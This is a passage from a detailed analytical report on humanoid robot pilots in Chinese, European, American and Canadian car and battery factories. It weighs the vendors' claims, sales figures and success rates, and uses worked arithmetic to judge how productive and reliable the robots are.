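2. An "intelligent sub-brain" helps the robots learn skills in parallel and pass them on to one another.

A coordinating system of this kind has to decide which robot does which part of a job and which jobs need two robots. If one robot sorts parts faster than another can carry them away, the system could send a second carrier, whereas two independently programmed robots would let the parts pile up.

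Wan Xin, who heads strategy and product at UQI, argues that factory robots depend on this collective intelligence and that the software car plants already use is a good foundation for it. That may be right for parts logistics, where demand shifts during the day. Collective intelligence matters less at a fixed station, where the line already determines each task and its timing.

Coordination also can't make up for unreliable robots. If five robots each complete their part of a job 95% of the time, and each depends on the one before, the whole job succeeds only about 77% of the time (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.774). To do better, the system would have to detect failures and quickly reassign the work. UBTech has not published how often it did so at Zeekr, or any success rate, cycle time, intervention count or run length for the group.

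Accounts also differ on whether this was production. Hu and Cheng wrote in April 2025 that a fleet had "officially commenced operational deployment". According to van der Hoeven in *Multi-Humanoid Robot Collaborative Training in Multi-Task, Multi-Scenario Settings*, UBTech called it collaborative practical training. In its annual results, the company called it a field trial. UBTech's descriptions are safer to rely on, since the company had good reason to claim routine work if it could.

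UBTech probably still owned most of the several dozen robots in the trial, and its sales figures support this. It reported that unit sales of full-size humanoids grew by 35,866.7% in 2025, to 1,079, which implies that it sold only three in 2024, when the first S1 robots were already at Zeekr. The growth rate for the first half of 2026 likewise implies that it sold 45 to all customers in the first half of 2025.

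On this evidence the stages are:

| Carmaker | Date of evidence | Reported task | Number of robots | Live line? | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeekr, S Lite | Before the S1 trial | Packing and securing cargo | Apparently one | Probably | 3 |
| Zeekr, S1 group | Autumn 2024 to spring 2025 | Carrying, sorting, assembly, inspection | Several dozen | Unclear | 2, possibly 3 |
| NIO | By July 2025 | Inspection or labelling | Apparently one | Unclear | 2, tentatively |
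| BYD | April to July 2025 | Inspection or labelling | Not disclosed | Unclear | 2, tentatively |
| Audi FAW | By July 2025 | Inspection or labelling | Not disclosed | Unclear | 2, tentatively |
| FAW-Volkswagen, Qingdao | By September 2025 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Unclear | 2, if training took place |
| Dongfeng Liuzhou | By September 2025 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Unclear | 2, if training took place |

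The S Lite would reach stage 4 if it worked whole shifts for those three weeks. Some of the other robots may also have reached later stages than the table shows, since carmakers often keep production data private.

### Half as productive as a person

In the January 2026 interview, Tam said the S2 was 30 to 50% as productive as human workers, and only in certain tasks, such as stacking boxes and quality control. UBTech hoped to reach 80% by 2027. The 30 to 50% figure is more believable than most in this field because companies rarely volunteer such unflattering numbers. Tam didn't explain how UBTech measured productivity, so it is unclear whether the range includes time lost to failures.

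No newer comparison with workers seems to have appeared by early December 2026. UBTech's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* instead reports a 75% success rate for loading and unloading in the laboratory. Figure's robot had already done this type of work on a live line in 2025. The 99.5% in UBTech's annual results measures how reliably its vision software locates objects to within millimetres, not whether the robot can then handle them without dropping them.

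Kelvin Lau, an analyst at Daiwa Capital Markets, thinks 80% might be enough, because robots need no breaks or holidays. Even a robot at half a worker's pace could pay for itself if it worked long enough. Take a worker who stacks 60 boxes an hour, or 480 in an eight-hour shift. The robot's daily output would be:

| Robot's pace compared with the worker's | 8 hours | 16 hours | 22 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
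| 30% | 144 boxes | 288 | 396 |
| 50% | 240 boxes | 480 | 660 |
| 80% | 384 boxes | 768 | 1,056 |

At half the worker's pace, the robot matches the output of an eight-hour shift after 16 hours and exceeds it by 37.5% after 22. At 30% of the worker's pace, it doesn't match that output even in 24 hours.

UBTech's humanoid revenue in 2025 averaged about RMB 760,000 per robot sold, including services. If a worker costs RMB 120,000 a year, a figure chosen purely for illustration, a robot working at half a worker's pace for 22 hours a day would replace RMB 165,000 of labour a year. It would pay for itself in about 4.6 years, before repairs, electricity and supervision. On a single eight-hour shift it would take nearly 13 years, probably longer than the robot would last.

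The calculation depends heavily on reliability. In 22 hours the half-pace robot makes 660 attempts, which save 11 hours of human work. Suppose each failure takes a person five minutes to put right:

| Success rate | Failures in 22 hours | Human time spent on them |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 13 | About 1 hour |
| 90% | 66 | 5.5 hours |
| 75% | 165 | 13.75 hours |

At 90%, half the saving disappears, and at 75% the helper spends longer correcting the robot than stacking the boxes by hand would take. The robot also loses working time whenever it waits for help, and someone has to be there at night to help it.

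A robot's longer hours can make up for its slower speed only where parts can build up in advance, as when it stacks boxes. At a station that has to keep pace with the line, a robot that needs 120 seconds can't take over from a worker who needs 60 seconds of a 76-second cycle. Many car plants also run more than one shift already, so a half-pace robot would cover only half of the work in each.

Wan estimates that replacing 15% of China's more than five million car-manufacturing workers would create demand for at least 750,000 humanoids within three to five years. This assumes that each robot replaces one worker. If robots worked the same hours but were half as productive, the job would take 1.5 million of them, and each would be worth half as much to the buyer.

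### Orders, sales and robots at work

UBTech's announcements mix several kinds of number, and only some of them refer to robots that a customer has received.

| Figure | Date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 robots | April 2025 | "Intended orders" |
| More than RMB 800 million | November 2025 | Value of orders |
| 500 robots | 2025 | Factory-type humanoids delivered, according to UBTech |
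| 1,079 robots | 2025 | Full-size humanoids sold |
| 921 robots | First half of 2026 | Full-size humanoids sold |
| More than 6,000 a year | End of 2025 | Production capacity |
| 10,000 robots | 2026 | Production target |
| Not disclosed | – | Humanoids working on car lines |

The order total comes from a company release, AAP's *UBTECH Humanoid Robot Walker S2 Begins Mass Production and Delivery*. Orders show that customers are interested, but they don't show that the robots are productive. Tam said manufacturers were racing to order humanoids to avoid falling behind competitors. A carmaker with that motive might buy a few robots to learn how to use them, even if they are slower than its workers.

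The sales figures are firmer. If UBTech sold 45 robots in the first half of 2025, it must have sold 1,034 in the second half. Unit sales then fell by about 11% in the first half of 2026, although they were still up almost 2,000% on a year earlier. Humanoid revenue fell from about RMB 782 million in the second half of 2025 to RMB 590 million in the first half of 2026. One weak half-year may mean little, especially if customers place orders to fit annual budgets, but the decline suggests that demand was not growing as fast as the year-on-year comparison implies.

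In September 2026 UBTech started production at its Liuzhou factory, which can build 10,000 humanoids a year, or one every ten minutes, according to Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026). UBTech's known sales in the first half of the year were fewer than 1,000 humanoids.

### Data-collection centres as buyers

Some of the robots went to data-collection centres, which don't manufacture products. People there teleoperate the robots to record training demonstrations, which is stage 2 work.

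In one publicly reported order of this kind, UBTech won a RMB 126 million contract in October 2025 to equip a data-collection and testing centre in Guangxi, mainly with the S2, according to TechNode's *UBTECH's Walker series humanoid robot orders exceed 630 million yuan in 2025* (2025). That was a fifth of the year's Walker orders up to then. At the average revenue per robot, the contract would cover about 165 robots, or fewer if much of the money went on other equipment and installation. If UBTech delivered them by the end of the year as planned, the centre may have taken about 15% of the humanoids UBTech sold in 2025.

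The order also shows that the term "industrial humanoid" does not reliably indicate where a robot works. The S2 counts as an industrial model wherever it is used, so the 500 factory robots that UBTech reported delivering in 2025 may include some in data-collection centres.

UBTech's filings don't settle the split. The company divides its humanoid revenue by sector:

| Sector | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
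|---|---|---|
| Education | RMB 61.0 million | RMB 21.2 million |
| Logistics | RMB 45.1 million | None |
| Other sectors | RMB 714.4 million | RMB 569.1 million |

"Other sectors" made up 87% of the revenue in 2025 and 96% in the first half of 2026. This category could include both car plants and data-collection centres, and UBTech does not appear to have published a breakdown. It listed Honda among the customers of its logistics business in 2026, in a passage about wheeled humanoids. But it recorded no humanoid revenue from logistics in those six months, so Honda probably received other kinds of robot.

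Outside analysts believe factories are not the main destination for humanoids in China. Marco Wang of the research firm Interact Analysis told the Financial Times that most deployments in the country were in government-sponsored research centres, which in his view "doesn't really mean anything about commercial operations". MERICS, a German think tank that studies China, puts the country's 2025 humanoid production at 12,800 and lists training centres and research labs ahead of logistics and manufacturing among the uses. MERICS's *UBTech* describes the company's partnerships with tech giants as limited to pilots and concept tests.

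These centres may still help the car plants eventually. UBTech expects to collect more than ten million pieces of industrial data a year, and better data could raise the robots' success rates. But the business carries a risk if public money pays for much of it. UBTech wrote down RMB 151.4 million in 2025 for bills it might not collect, mainly because some government-related customers paid late. It did not say whether those customers had bought humanoids.

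### Were the massed robots real?

On 12 November 2025 UBTech posted a video of hundreds of S2 robots in a warehouse. The robots turned their heads and waved their arms in unison, then marched into shipping containers. Two days later Figure's Brett Adcock called the video computer-generated, pointing to the ceiling lights reflected in the robots' heads. "The bot in front is real – everything behind it is fake," he wrote (Ngo, 2025, *'It is fake'*).

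UBTech replied that the video was "100 percent real footage shot on-site" and released a second clip, an unedited single take with the original sound. Global Times' *Doubts on China's robotics strength* (2025) carried the reply and the company's invitation to critics to see the industry in China for themselves. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper and openly took UBTech's side. Adcock runs a competitor and had himself described one robot at BMW as a "fleet".

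UBTech's later sales figures make the footage more plausible. The company sold more than a thousand humanoids in the second half of 2025, so it could have gathered several hundred in a warehouse that November. This doesn't prove that every frame is real, and no independent examination of the footage seems to have followed. Even if the footage is genuine, the march would be a staged demonstration (stage 1), since robots can walk into a container in step without being able to sort car parts.

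## XPeng and other Chinese carmakers' robots

XPeng, an electric carmaker in Guangzhou, builds its own humanoid, as Xiaomi and Tesla do. It tried the two-legged robot, Iron, in its car factory for about a year before giving up on using it there. In November 2025 its chief executive, He Xiaopeng, said that humanoids wore out quickly when tightening screws in factories and that a new hand cost as much as several years of a worker's wages. XPeng now plans to use Iron in its showrooms first. Of the pilots using Chinese robots from companies other than Xiaomi and UBTech, the best documented are in battery production, not car assembly.

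### A year of tightening screws

When XPeng unveiled its Iron robot, the company said Iron was already working on the production lines for its P7+ car, according to Maginative's *XPENG Unveils Iron Humanoid Robot, Already Operational in EV Factory*. In April 2025, Shi Xiaoxin, who directs XPeng's robot products, emphasized training more. Shi said several Irons were working and gathering data in the company's factory and headquarters. XPeng's team recorded people and the robot doing the same task under the same conditions, then used the comparison to improve the software, unwire.hk (2025) reported.

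He described the outcome on 5 November 2025, at XPeng's annual technology event. Iron had tightened screws with a drill on the assembly line, which XPeng had believed was the easiest human task to replace. According to Electrek's *Xpeng AI Day* (2025), the company concluded after a year that this would not be efficient at scale. The robot performed worse than employees and was expensive to repair and replace. GMT8 Press' *He Xiaopeng responds to the commercial landing scene of humanoid robots* (2025) adds the remarks about rapid wear and the price of a hand. The natural reading is that the hand was the part that wore out, though neither account says so outright.

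He Xiaopeng's account is easier to believe because it is unflattering, but it also helped him explain why XPeng would send Iron to its showrooms instead. XPeng did not publish how many robots it used, how many screws they tightened or how many hands it replaced, so it is impossible to tell whether a hand lasted days or months. The trial fits stage 2 (practice) or, if the screws went into cars for sale, stage 3 (a short live trial). A year on the line could put it at stage 4, but XPeng has not shown that Iron worked whole shifts.

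### Why a nut is easier on the hand than a drill

Four months after He's remarks, Xiaomi announced its trial at the nut station. Both jobs involve threaded fasteners, but they put quite different loads on the robot's hand. Xiaomi's robot only places the nut, and a machine tightens it.

A robot using a drill has to hold up the tool and keep it in line with the screw. It also has to stop the tool from twisting out of its grip as the screw tightens. If the screw needs 5 newton-metres of torque and the hand grips the tool 10 centimetres from the screw's axis, the hand has to resist about 50 newtons (5 ÷ 0.1), roughly the weight of 5 kilograms, at the end of every screw. A 20-gram nut pulls on the fingers with about 0.2 newtons. These values are illustrations, because neither company has published the forces on its robot's hand. Xiaomi's robot needs more force to push the nut over a magnetic pin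 and sometimes work it loose than to hold it, but the station's tightening unit absorbs the twist that a hand-held drill would pass on to the robot.

The nut job may be harder on the fingers in another way, because the hand has to open and close for every nut. A robot driving screws can keep hold of the drill and move little more than its trigger finger. At one nut per 76-second cycle, the nut job requires about 379 grasps in an eight-hour shift and 95,000 in a year of 250 shifts. Repeated movement can wear tendons and gears even when the load is light, a problem Tesla also has with Optimus. XPeng's experience is therefore fairly weak evidence that Xiaomi's hands will wear out at the nut station, but Xiaomi has not published how long they last.

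He Xiaopeng's point about cost applies to both jobs. If a hand costs as much as three years of a worker's wages, it has to do three years of that worker's job to pay for itself, before counting the cost of the rest of the robot. At the nut station, that would be about 284,000 grasps. Running two shifts would recover the money sooner, but the hand would still have to last for the same number of grasps. If a hand wore out every month, replacing it would cost 36 years' wages each year.

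A carmaker could avoid much of this by fixing the screwdriver directly to the robot's wrist, as on conventional screwdriving robots, so that no fingers carry the load. A support arm beside the station could also absorb the twist. Either change would weaken the case for a humanoid, which is supposed to use a worker's tools and station without alterations. He Xiaopeng seems to accept some of this compromise. He expects factory and home robots to have different hands, and robots to change hands for different settings, according to GMT8 Press' *He Xiaopeng talks about mass production of robots* (2025).

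### Iron's move to the showroom

At the November 2025 event, He Xiaopeng reluctantly estimated that humanoids would need another three to five years to become useful in industry, which means 2028 to 2030. He sounded more optimistic later that month in XPeng's *XPEV Q3 2025 Earnings Call*, where he told investors he hoped Iron would be working in XPeng's stores, campuses and factories by the end of 2026. He also imagined the company selling more than a million robots a year by 2030. His hopes for 2026 could be consistent with his earlier estimate if the factory robots were to guide visitors or patrol the site, since he listed tour guiding, retail assistance and patrols as Iron's first jobs.

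XPeng has since invested heavily in making the robot:

- In June 2026 He took over as head of the robot business, with a target of mass production by the end of the year, according to ifeng Tech's *He Xiaopeng Takes Personal Charge of the Robot Business* (2026).
- In August the business raised more than $900 million from investors.
- In September it opened a production line for Iron, and machines carry out more than 80% of the line's core processes, the company told Xinhua's *XPeng starts humanoid robot production line, targets mass production by year-end* (2026).
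- By November its spending on robot research and development for the year was approaching RMB 3 billion, and nearly 10,000 people from the car business were supporting the work.

None of this shows that Iron has done factory work. The automated line makes robots, but XPeng has not said that Iron does any of the assembly. Xinhua listed inspections and handling small items among Iron's first tasks at XPeng's stores and industrial parks. Those tasks could take place on a factory site, but XPeng has not named a workstation or reported any results.

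At the next technology event, on 25 November 2026, He said that Iron would enter mass production in January 2027 and "intern" at XPeng's Chinese stores in the first quarter. Gasgoo's *XPENG IRON Production Set for January 2027, Official Debut Slated for Q2* (2026) reports that the robot will start as a shopping guide and tour guide, then move on to training, livestreaming and hosting. MyDrivers' *XPeng's IRON Humanoid Robot Has a 1:1 Dexterous Hand* (2026) still gives the end of 2026 as the start of production. With either date, XPeng is very unlikely to meet He's earlier hope of having production robots working in its car plants by the end of 2026.

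The new hand is much more complex than using a drill requires. It can move in 21 independent ways, the same number as the hand Xiaomi introduced in October, and has 375 touch sensors. According to MyDrivers, it can pick up a crisp or an egg, and it solved a Rubik's cube on stage. XPeng also says it can use tools and do fine assembly. The palm stays between 25 and 40°C to make it pleasant to hold, which is useful in a showroom but not on a car line. XPeng does not appear to have published the hand's lifespan or price, although durability and cost were the two problems that ended the screw work.

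Gasgoo reports that he also said the hand's abilities were still at an early stage and that Iron suited stable, repetitive tasks for now. The robot runs for an hour and a half after twenty minutes of charging. At that rate, it would work for about six and a half hours of an eight-hour shift. A station on a moving line would need a second robot to cover the gaps, whereas customers in a showroom can wait or talk to someone else.

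### Robots in battery and parts plants

Other Chinese pilots have gone further, according to their suppliers. Galaxy General, a Beijing company also known as Galbot, reported in June 2026 that its Galbot S1 was handling and picking materials on production lines at CATL, a large maker of car batteries. Gasgoo says the robot passed acceptance testing at CATL's base in Ningde in March and has since replaced human workers in these tasks.

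Customer acceptance and a job that people no longer do are both evidence for stage 5, routine work. No pilot by Xiaomi, Figure, Tesla or UBTech has comparable evidence. But the claim comes from the supplier, which did not disclose the number of robots or a success rate. CATL's plant also makes batteries, not cars. It is unclear whether one robot replaced one worker or several robots shared a job. The stage 5 label for this pilot is therefore tentative.

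SAIC-GM, a joint venture of SAIC and General Motors, has a robot on the battery line for its Buick E7. The Shanghai company AgiBot, also called Zhiyuan, developed the robot, "Nengzai No. 1", with SAIC-GM. AgiBot reported in the summer of 2026 that the robot had been in use since March. It positions parts to within 0.1 millimetres, processes camera and depth data for several battery cells in one second, and takes about two seconds per unit.

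The pace is impressive, but speed and precision figures don't measure how often the robot fails. At two seconds a unit, a robot with a 99% success rate would fail about once every 200 seconds, and one with a 99.9% rate about once every 33 minutes. AgiBot's figures would also fit a conventional arm with good cameras, so without a description of the robot's body, "Nengzai No. 1" is only weak evidence about humanoids.

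AgiBot's A2-W is easier to classify, since it has two arms and rolls on wheels. In August 2025 the company announced that Fulin P.M., a parts supplier to Volkswagen, BYD, XPeng and others, had bought nearly 100 of them for a factory in Mianyang. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai-made robots become full-time factory workers* (2025) puts the deal at tens of millions of yuan, which implies between RMB 200,000 and RMB 1 million per robot. AgiBot called the robots "full-time employees" and presented the deal as a move from testing to large-scale commercial use. The purchase shows that Fulin was willing to pay for the robots, but not that all of them worked regular shifts, so it can't establish which stage the deployment reached.

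| Robot and site | Task | Number of robots | Result reported | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iron, XPeng | Tightening screws with a drill | Not disclosed | Worse than employees; abandoned | 2 or 3 |
| Galbot S1, CATL battery plant | Handling and picking materials | Not disclosed | Passed acceptance testing | 5, tentatively |
| "Nengzai No. 1", SAIC-GM battery line | Processing battery cells | Not disclosed | About 2 seconds per unit, within 0.1 mm | 3, possibly 4 |
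| AgiBot A2-W, Fulin parts factory | Unclear | Nearly 100 bought | Purchase worth tens of millions of yuan | Unclear |

Like Xiaomi's robots, the Galbot S1 at CATL picks things up and moves them. In such jobs the hand mostly carries the object's weight and doesn't have to grip a powered tool as it twists. XPeng may have started with a job that was easy for a person but unusually hard on a robot's hand.

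Less is publicly known about Chery's and Changan's robots. IT Home's *Xiaomi Robots Complete Eight-Hour Production-Line Validation in a Car Factory for the First Time* (2026) lists both among the carmakers bringing humanoids into their plants, along with SAIC, XPeng and NIO. It gives no task, number of robots or result for any of the five, so it can't establish what stage they have reached. Being listed is also weak evidence that a carmaker is using humanoids, since XPeng is included even though it had dropped its robots' only known assembly job a year earlier.

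### Labour shortages and government support

Suppliers attribute the interest in these robots mainly to a shortage of workers. Wan Xin of UBTech's logistics subsidiary says car plants struggle most to fill jobs in assembly, picking and inspection, where people bend often and stand for long periods. Cang Yu, a vice-president at Galaxy General, told Gasgoo that Chinese manufacturers also have trouble finding staff for their plants in Europe and Mexico. Both work for companies that sell robots. Their argument fits the picking work at CATL better than screw work.

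Shi credited central and local government policy, and the suppliers clustered around Shenzhen, Guangzhou and Shanghai, with making robot development much more efficient in China than elsewhere. The remark is general and comes from a company that benefits from government support, and it doesn't show that the state pushes carmakers to put humanoids on their production lines. Public money has a clearer role in the data-collection centres that buy UBTech's robots.

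Carmakers may want labels in different places on otherwise identical battery packs. Cang also argues that rebuilding a conventional automated line for such differences can take so long that the next model arrives before the manufacturer has recovered the cost. A robot that learns from demonstrations could adapt faster, provided that retraining it takes less time than altering the line. To show that it does, Galaxy General would need to publish how long the Galbot S1 took to learn each job at CATL and how many failures followed a change of product.

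## Pilots at BMW Leipzig, Mercedes-Benz, Hyundai and Toyota Canada

In February 2026 Toyota's Canadian manufacturing subsidiary agreed to pay for humanoid robots in its operations, after trying them for about a year. BMW's Leipzig plant, Mercedes-Benz and Hyundai are still testing theirs. Only the Mercedes-Benz trial appears to have a published success rate, 96%. Google DeepMind, whose software controlled the robot, reported that figure but not the number of attempts.

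### AEON at BMW's Leipzig plant

After piloting Figure's robots at Spartanburg, BMW chose AEON, a wheeled robot from Hexagon Robotics in Zürich, for its first humanoid pilot in Europe. Hexagon Robotics' parent company has long supplied BMW with sensors and software. AEON is 1.65 metres tall, weighs 60 kilograms and rolls at up to 2.5 metres per second on wheels at the ends of its legs, according to BMW Group's *Leipzig debut* (2026). Its torso can carry different hands, grippers or scanners.

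Arnaud Robert, the president of Hexagon Robotics, presented AEON to journalists in Munich. According to the news site BMWBLOG, he said the company had tested several ways of moving and found that wheels used the least energy and covered distance fastest. Factory floors are usually very even, so a robot that stays on one floor has little need for legs.

AEON can change its own battery in 23 seconds. At Spartanburg, one robot charged while another worked, so BMW needed two robots for one post. A robot that swaps its own battery could cover a post alone if it is reliable enough.

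#### Four steps to the pilot

AEON has now reached the last of BMW's four steps for approving a robot:

| Step | What happens | When AEON reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Paper assessment | BMW compares the robot with set criteria for maturity and industrial use | By late 2025 |
| Laboratory test | The robot tries real BMW tasks at its manufacturer's site | By late 2025 |
| Test deployment | The robot works briefly in a BMW plant under production conditions | December 2025, with a second test planned from April 2026 |
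| Pilot | BMW integrates the robot into production step by step | June 2026 |

According to heise online's *Pilot project*, Hexagon recreates part of the production environment for the laboratory test to find out whether and how the robot would fit in. Finding a problem in the laboratory is much cheaper than finding it on a production line that has to keep moving.

BMW also assesses every project against five criteria: industrial manageability, security, economic viability, integration capability and scalability. It has not published what a robot must achieve on any of them. AEON's progress to the pilot therefore shows that BMW thought the robot was worth testing further, but not that it had met a particular success rate.

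Michael Nikolaides, who runs BMW's production network, said the company avoids "black box" models in live production. That rule is hard to meet with a robot that learns from demonstrations, because nobody can tell from a trained network why the robot moved its hand in a certain way. BMW may mean only that it wants access to the model and its training data.

#### The work at Leipzig

BMW plans to use AEON in assembling high-voltage batteries and manufacturing exterior parts. Battery work is an attractive choice because employees wear cumbersome protective gear and repeat the same movements. BMW has two AEON robots for the pilot, which are to work on the two jobs at the same time.

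Neither job is on the final assembly line, where Leipzig completes a car every 55 to 56 seconds and workers climb into moving cars. BMW told the journalists in Munich that it could not see a robot doing that in the near future. A robot with a 98% success rate would also fail more often at Leipzig's pace, about every 46 minutes compared with every 63 minutes on Xiaomi's 76-second line.

BMW's teams will also test how to adapt workstations to the robot. At Spartanburg they had already added barriers and partitions and improved the hall's mobile network. These changes are modest, but they weaken the argument that a humanoid can take a worker's place in an unaltered factory.

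In the presentation, Hexagon said that about 20 teleoperated demonstrations are enough for AEON to work autonomously. BMW's specialists, however, recorded about 2,000 demonstrations of a single task, picking parts out of a bin, and then trained the model overnight. If each demonstration took 30 seconds, recording 2,000 would take nearly 17 hours, which is still quick for factory automation. Twenty demonstrations may be enough for a simple movement, but BMW's figure is the better guide to a factory job in which parts lie in a different position each time.

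AEON also inspected a car door in Munich, using a scanner that records a million points per second at a resolution of 50 microns (0.05 millimetres). Scanning a square metre with one point every 50 microns takes 400 million points and nearly seven minutes, during which about seven cars would leave the line. A single robot therefore could not scan every door in full detail, but it could check a sample of doors or only the critical edges of each one. An ordinary robot arm could hold the same scanner, so apart from travelling between stations, AEON makes little use of its human shape in this job.

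#### Results since June

BMW started the pilot phase in June 2026, according to dpa-AFX's *BMW Tests Humanoid Robots in Production* (2026). Hexagon Robotics announced on 12 June that AEON was beginning to perform production tasks in the plant while training for others. The announcement, *New milestone with BMW Group* (2026), does not name these tasks, but one of its photographs shows AEON scanning a car with a laser.

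Battery assembly was less advanced, and Hexagon said it expected this work to move from the "Innovation Garage" into the factory later in the pilot. It also promised that AEON would be "deployed in production by the end of 2026", which is odd if the robot was already performing production tasks in June. Most likely, the June work was supervised practice on real tasks and "deployed" means something closer to regular use.

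In late July, *Humanoid Robots*, in the Austrian trade magazine INDUSTRIEMAGAZIN, still described the Leipzig work as testing. Neither BMW nor Hexagon appears to have published a success rate, cycle time, parts count or run length since the pilot began. With less than four weeks of the year left, they also do not seem to have announced that AEON has met the production target.

The production tasks fit stage 3, a short trial at a live station, but this classification is tentative because Hexagon did not say how long AEON worked on them. Battery assembly was at stage 2, practice away from live production, when Hexagon last described it. BMW calls the whole project a pilot, but nothing published so far supports stage 4.

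Volvo has since begun training Hexagon's AEON for repetitive and physically tiring jobs at its plant in Ghent, Belgium, and wants the robots in production by mid-2027, according to *After BMW and Mercedes, Volvo Brings Humanoid Robots into Its Factories* (Guyot, 2026). This work is also at stage 2. A second customer is a good sign for Hexagon, but Volvo's decision is weak evidence about AEON's performance at Leipzig unless BMW shared unpublished results with Volvo.

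### Apollo at Mercedes-Benz

Mercedes-Benz has invested in Apptronik, the American maker of the two-legged robot Apollo. In March 2025 Mercedes was testing Apollo at its Digital Factory Campus in Berlin, on jobs such as carrying components and helping workers on the line, according to Autocar's *Mercedes-Benz begins using AI robotics to make its cars* (2025). These tests belong in stage 2 because the campus is for trying out production methods and Mercedes does not seem to have published any results from them.

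Twenty months later, on 10 November 2026, Google DeepMind introduced a vision-language-action model that Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, called the company's most capable yet. The company reported that the model had controlled Apollo 2 robots, a newer version of Apollo, on Mercedes production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany, with a 96% success rate.

#### Sorting brackets

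The robot had to pick loose metal brackets from a bin in the order the line would need them and put them into the right containers. This task is called sequencing, and Figure 03 is learning it at Spartanburg.

According to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot "Brain," Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026), one model, Gemini Robotics ER, kept track of the whole procedure, and another, Gemini Robotics 2.5, moved the arms and hands. The robot can therefore fail in two ways. It can drop a bracket or miss the container, which a camera should detect. It can also lose its place in the sequence and put a bracket neatly into the wrong container, which is harder to detect.

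Google did not publish what counted as a success. The 96% could be the share of brackets that reached the right container, or the share of containers that the robot filled without a mistake. If a container takes ten brackets and errors are independent, a robot that places each bracket correctly 96% of the time fills only about 66% of containers without a mistake (0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.66). Under the same assumptions, a robot that fills 96% of containers correctly places about 99.6% of brackets correctly. A person would need to check the first robot's work constantly, while the second robot would be close to useful.

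Google didn't publish the number of attempts either, nor the length of the trial or the cycle time of the line, according to ifeng's *DeepMind Releases Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). With 48 successes in 50 attempts, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 86% to 99.5%, while 480 in 500 would narrow it to between 94% and 97.5%. The figure also combines two plants, so the robot could have done well in one and poorly in the other.

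Monitor's *Google's Artificial Intelligence Sorts Car Parts in Mercedes Factories* (2026) adds that Google did not say how often people had to help or how the robots compared with workers. Xiaomi's figures for March allow a rough count of the failures. The Apollo 2 figures show only that about one attempt in 25 failed, and what counted as an attempt is unclear.

#### From the laboratory to the line

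Jeff Cardenas, Apptronik's chief executive, said the model improved markedly after only a few weeks of additional training and that its performance dropped only slightly when the robots moved to the real Mercedes line, ifeng Tech reported. He gave no numbers, but if he is right, the success rate in the laboratory must have been a little above 96%. Apptronik has a commercial interest in the claim, but a small drop would be important because light, clutter and worn bins differ between a laboratory and a factory. The robot hand in Xiaomi's touch experiments also did far worse on real objects than in simulation.

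The weeks of training on one job probably explain much of the 96%. Google's previous model, Gemini Robotics 2, did much worse when the company tested it on Apollo across a range of tasks. humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* lists these results:

| Task | Success rate reported by Google |
|---|---|
| Unscrewing a light bulb | 92% |
| Picking things up from a shelf | 76.3% |
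| Picking things up from a table | 68.4% |
| Picking things up from the floor | 45.7% |
| Tying a rubbish bag | 44% |
| Closing or opening a ziplock bag | 40% |
| Screwing in a light bulb | 36% |
| Using a dustpan | 32% |

The two light-bulb tasks are the most useful comparison for a car factory. Unscrewing a bulb needs only a grip and a twist, but screwing one in requires lining up the thread first, which the robot managed about a third of the time. Assembly work has many such steps, unlike sorting brackets, which has none.

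Google reported that the new model's success rates were 30 to 100% higher than an earlier baseline in laboratory tests on more than 200 tasks. Even if the new model doubled the 36% success rate for screwing in a bulb, it would still fail more than one time in four. The results at Mercedes are therefore evidence that a robot can learn to sort one kind of part well, but they provide little evidence about whether the same robot could fit those brackets to a car.

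Google describes the project as a proof of concept. It fits stage 3 because the robots worked on lines in active use, but this label is tentative without a duration or parts count.

### Atlas at Hyundai's Georgia plant

Hyundai Motor Group controls Boston Dynamics, the American maker of the two-legged robot Atlas, so like Xiaomi and Tesla it can test its own robot in its own plants. In January 2026 the American TV programme *60 Minutes* showed an Atlas sorting roof racks for the assembly line without human help at Hyundai's new car plant near Savannah, Georgia. The broadcast shows that the robot did the job, but not how often it failed off camera. Hyundai presented the work as training, which makes it stage 2.

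At the CES technology fair in Las Vegas the same week, Hyundai and Boston Dynamics presented the version of Atlas that they intend to manufacture. It is about 1.9 metres tall, weighs 90 kilograms and can lift up to 50 kilograms, far more than most of the robots in other car plants. Hyundai also published a timetable:

| Year | Hyundai's plan |
|---|---|
| 2026 | Open a centre in the United States where robots train on factory tasks |
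| 2028 | Start using Atlas for parts sequencing in Georgia |
| 2028 | Have the capacity to build 30,000 robots a year |
| 2030 | Extend Atlas's work to assembling components |

These are all targets, and Hyundai's timetable is more cautious than Tesla's. Its dates match the estimate by XPeng's He Xiaopeng that humanoids would become useful in industry between 2028 and 2030. Hyundai also leaves two years between sequencing and assembly, which is reasonable because fitting a part is much harder than moving it. The 30,000 robots a year would be far more than one plant could use for sequencing, so Hyundai must expect to put them in many factories or sell most of them.

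#### The union's objection

Hyundai Motor's union in South Korea objected later that month. It warned of a shock to employment and said no robot could enter a workplace without an agreement between labour and management.

The union argued that covering one post around the clock takes three workers, each costing roughly 100 million won a year, while a robot needs only maintenance after the company buys it. This assumes that a robot does as much in an hour as a person. At the 30 to 50% of a worker's productivity that UBTech gave for its Walker S2, a robot working around the clock would replace between 0.9 and 1.5 workers, not three. The robots the union fears don't exist yet, but Hyundai is planning for them, so the union has good reason to negotiate before they arrive.

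When Hyundai presented Atlas, it had said the robots would take over dangerous and repetitive work while people trained and supervised them. That may well be true of the jobs that remain, but it leaves open how many there will be. If one person can supervise ten robots, the new jobs will replace only a fraction of those lost.

The Korean union has no authority over the Georgia plant, so its objection need not delay the sequencing planned for 2028. The objection matters more at Hyundai's plants in South Korea, where the company could still need a labour agreement before using a robot that has passed every technical test.

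### Digit at Toyota Canada

Toyota Motor Manufacturing Canada builds the RAV4 and other models in Ontario. In February 2026, after a trial of about a year, it and the American company Agility Robotics announced a commercial agreement for Digit, a two-legged robot. Agility designed Digit mainly to carry totes, the plastic bins that hold parts.

At Toyota, Digit unloads totes from an automated tugger, a small vehicle that pulls carts of parts around the plant. Toyota uses seven of the robots, according to press reports. It pays to use them as a service instead of buying them.

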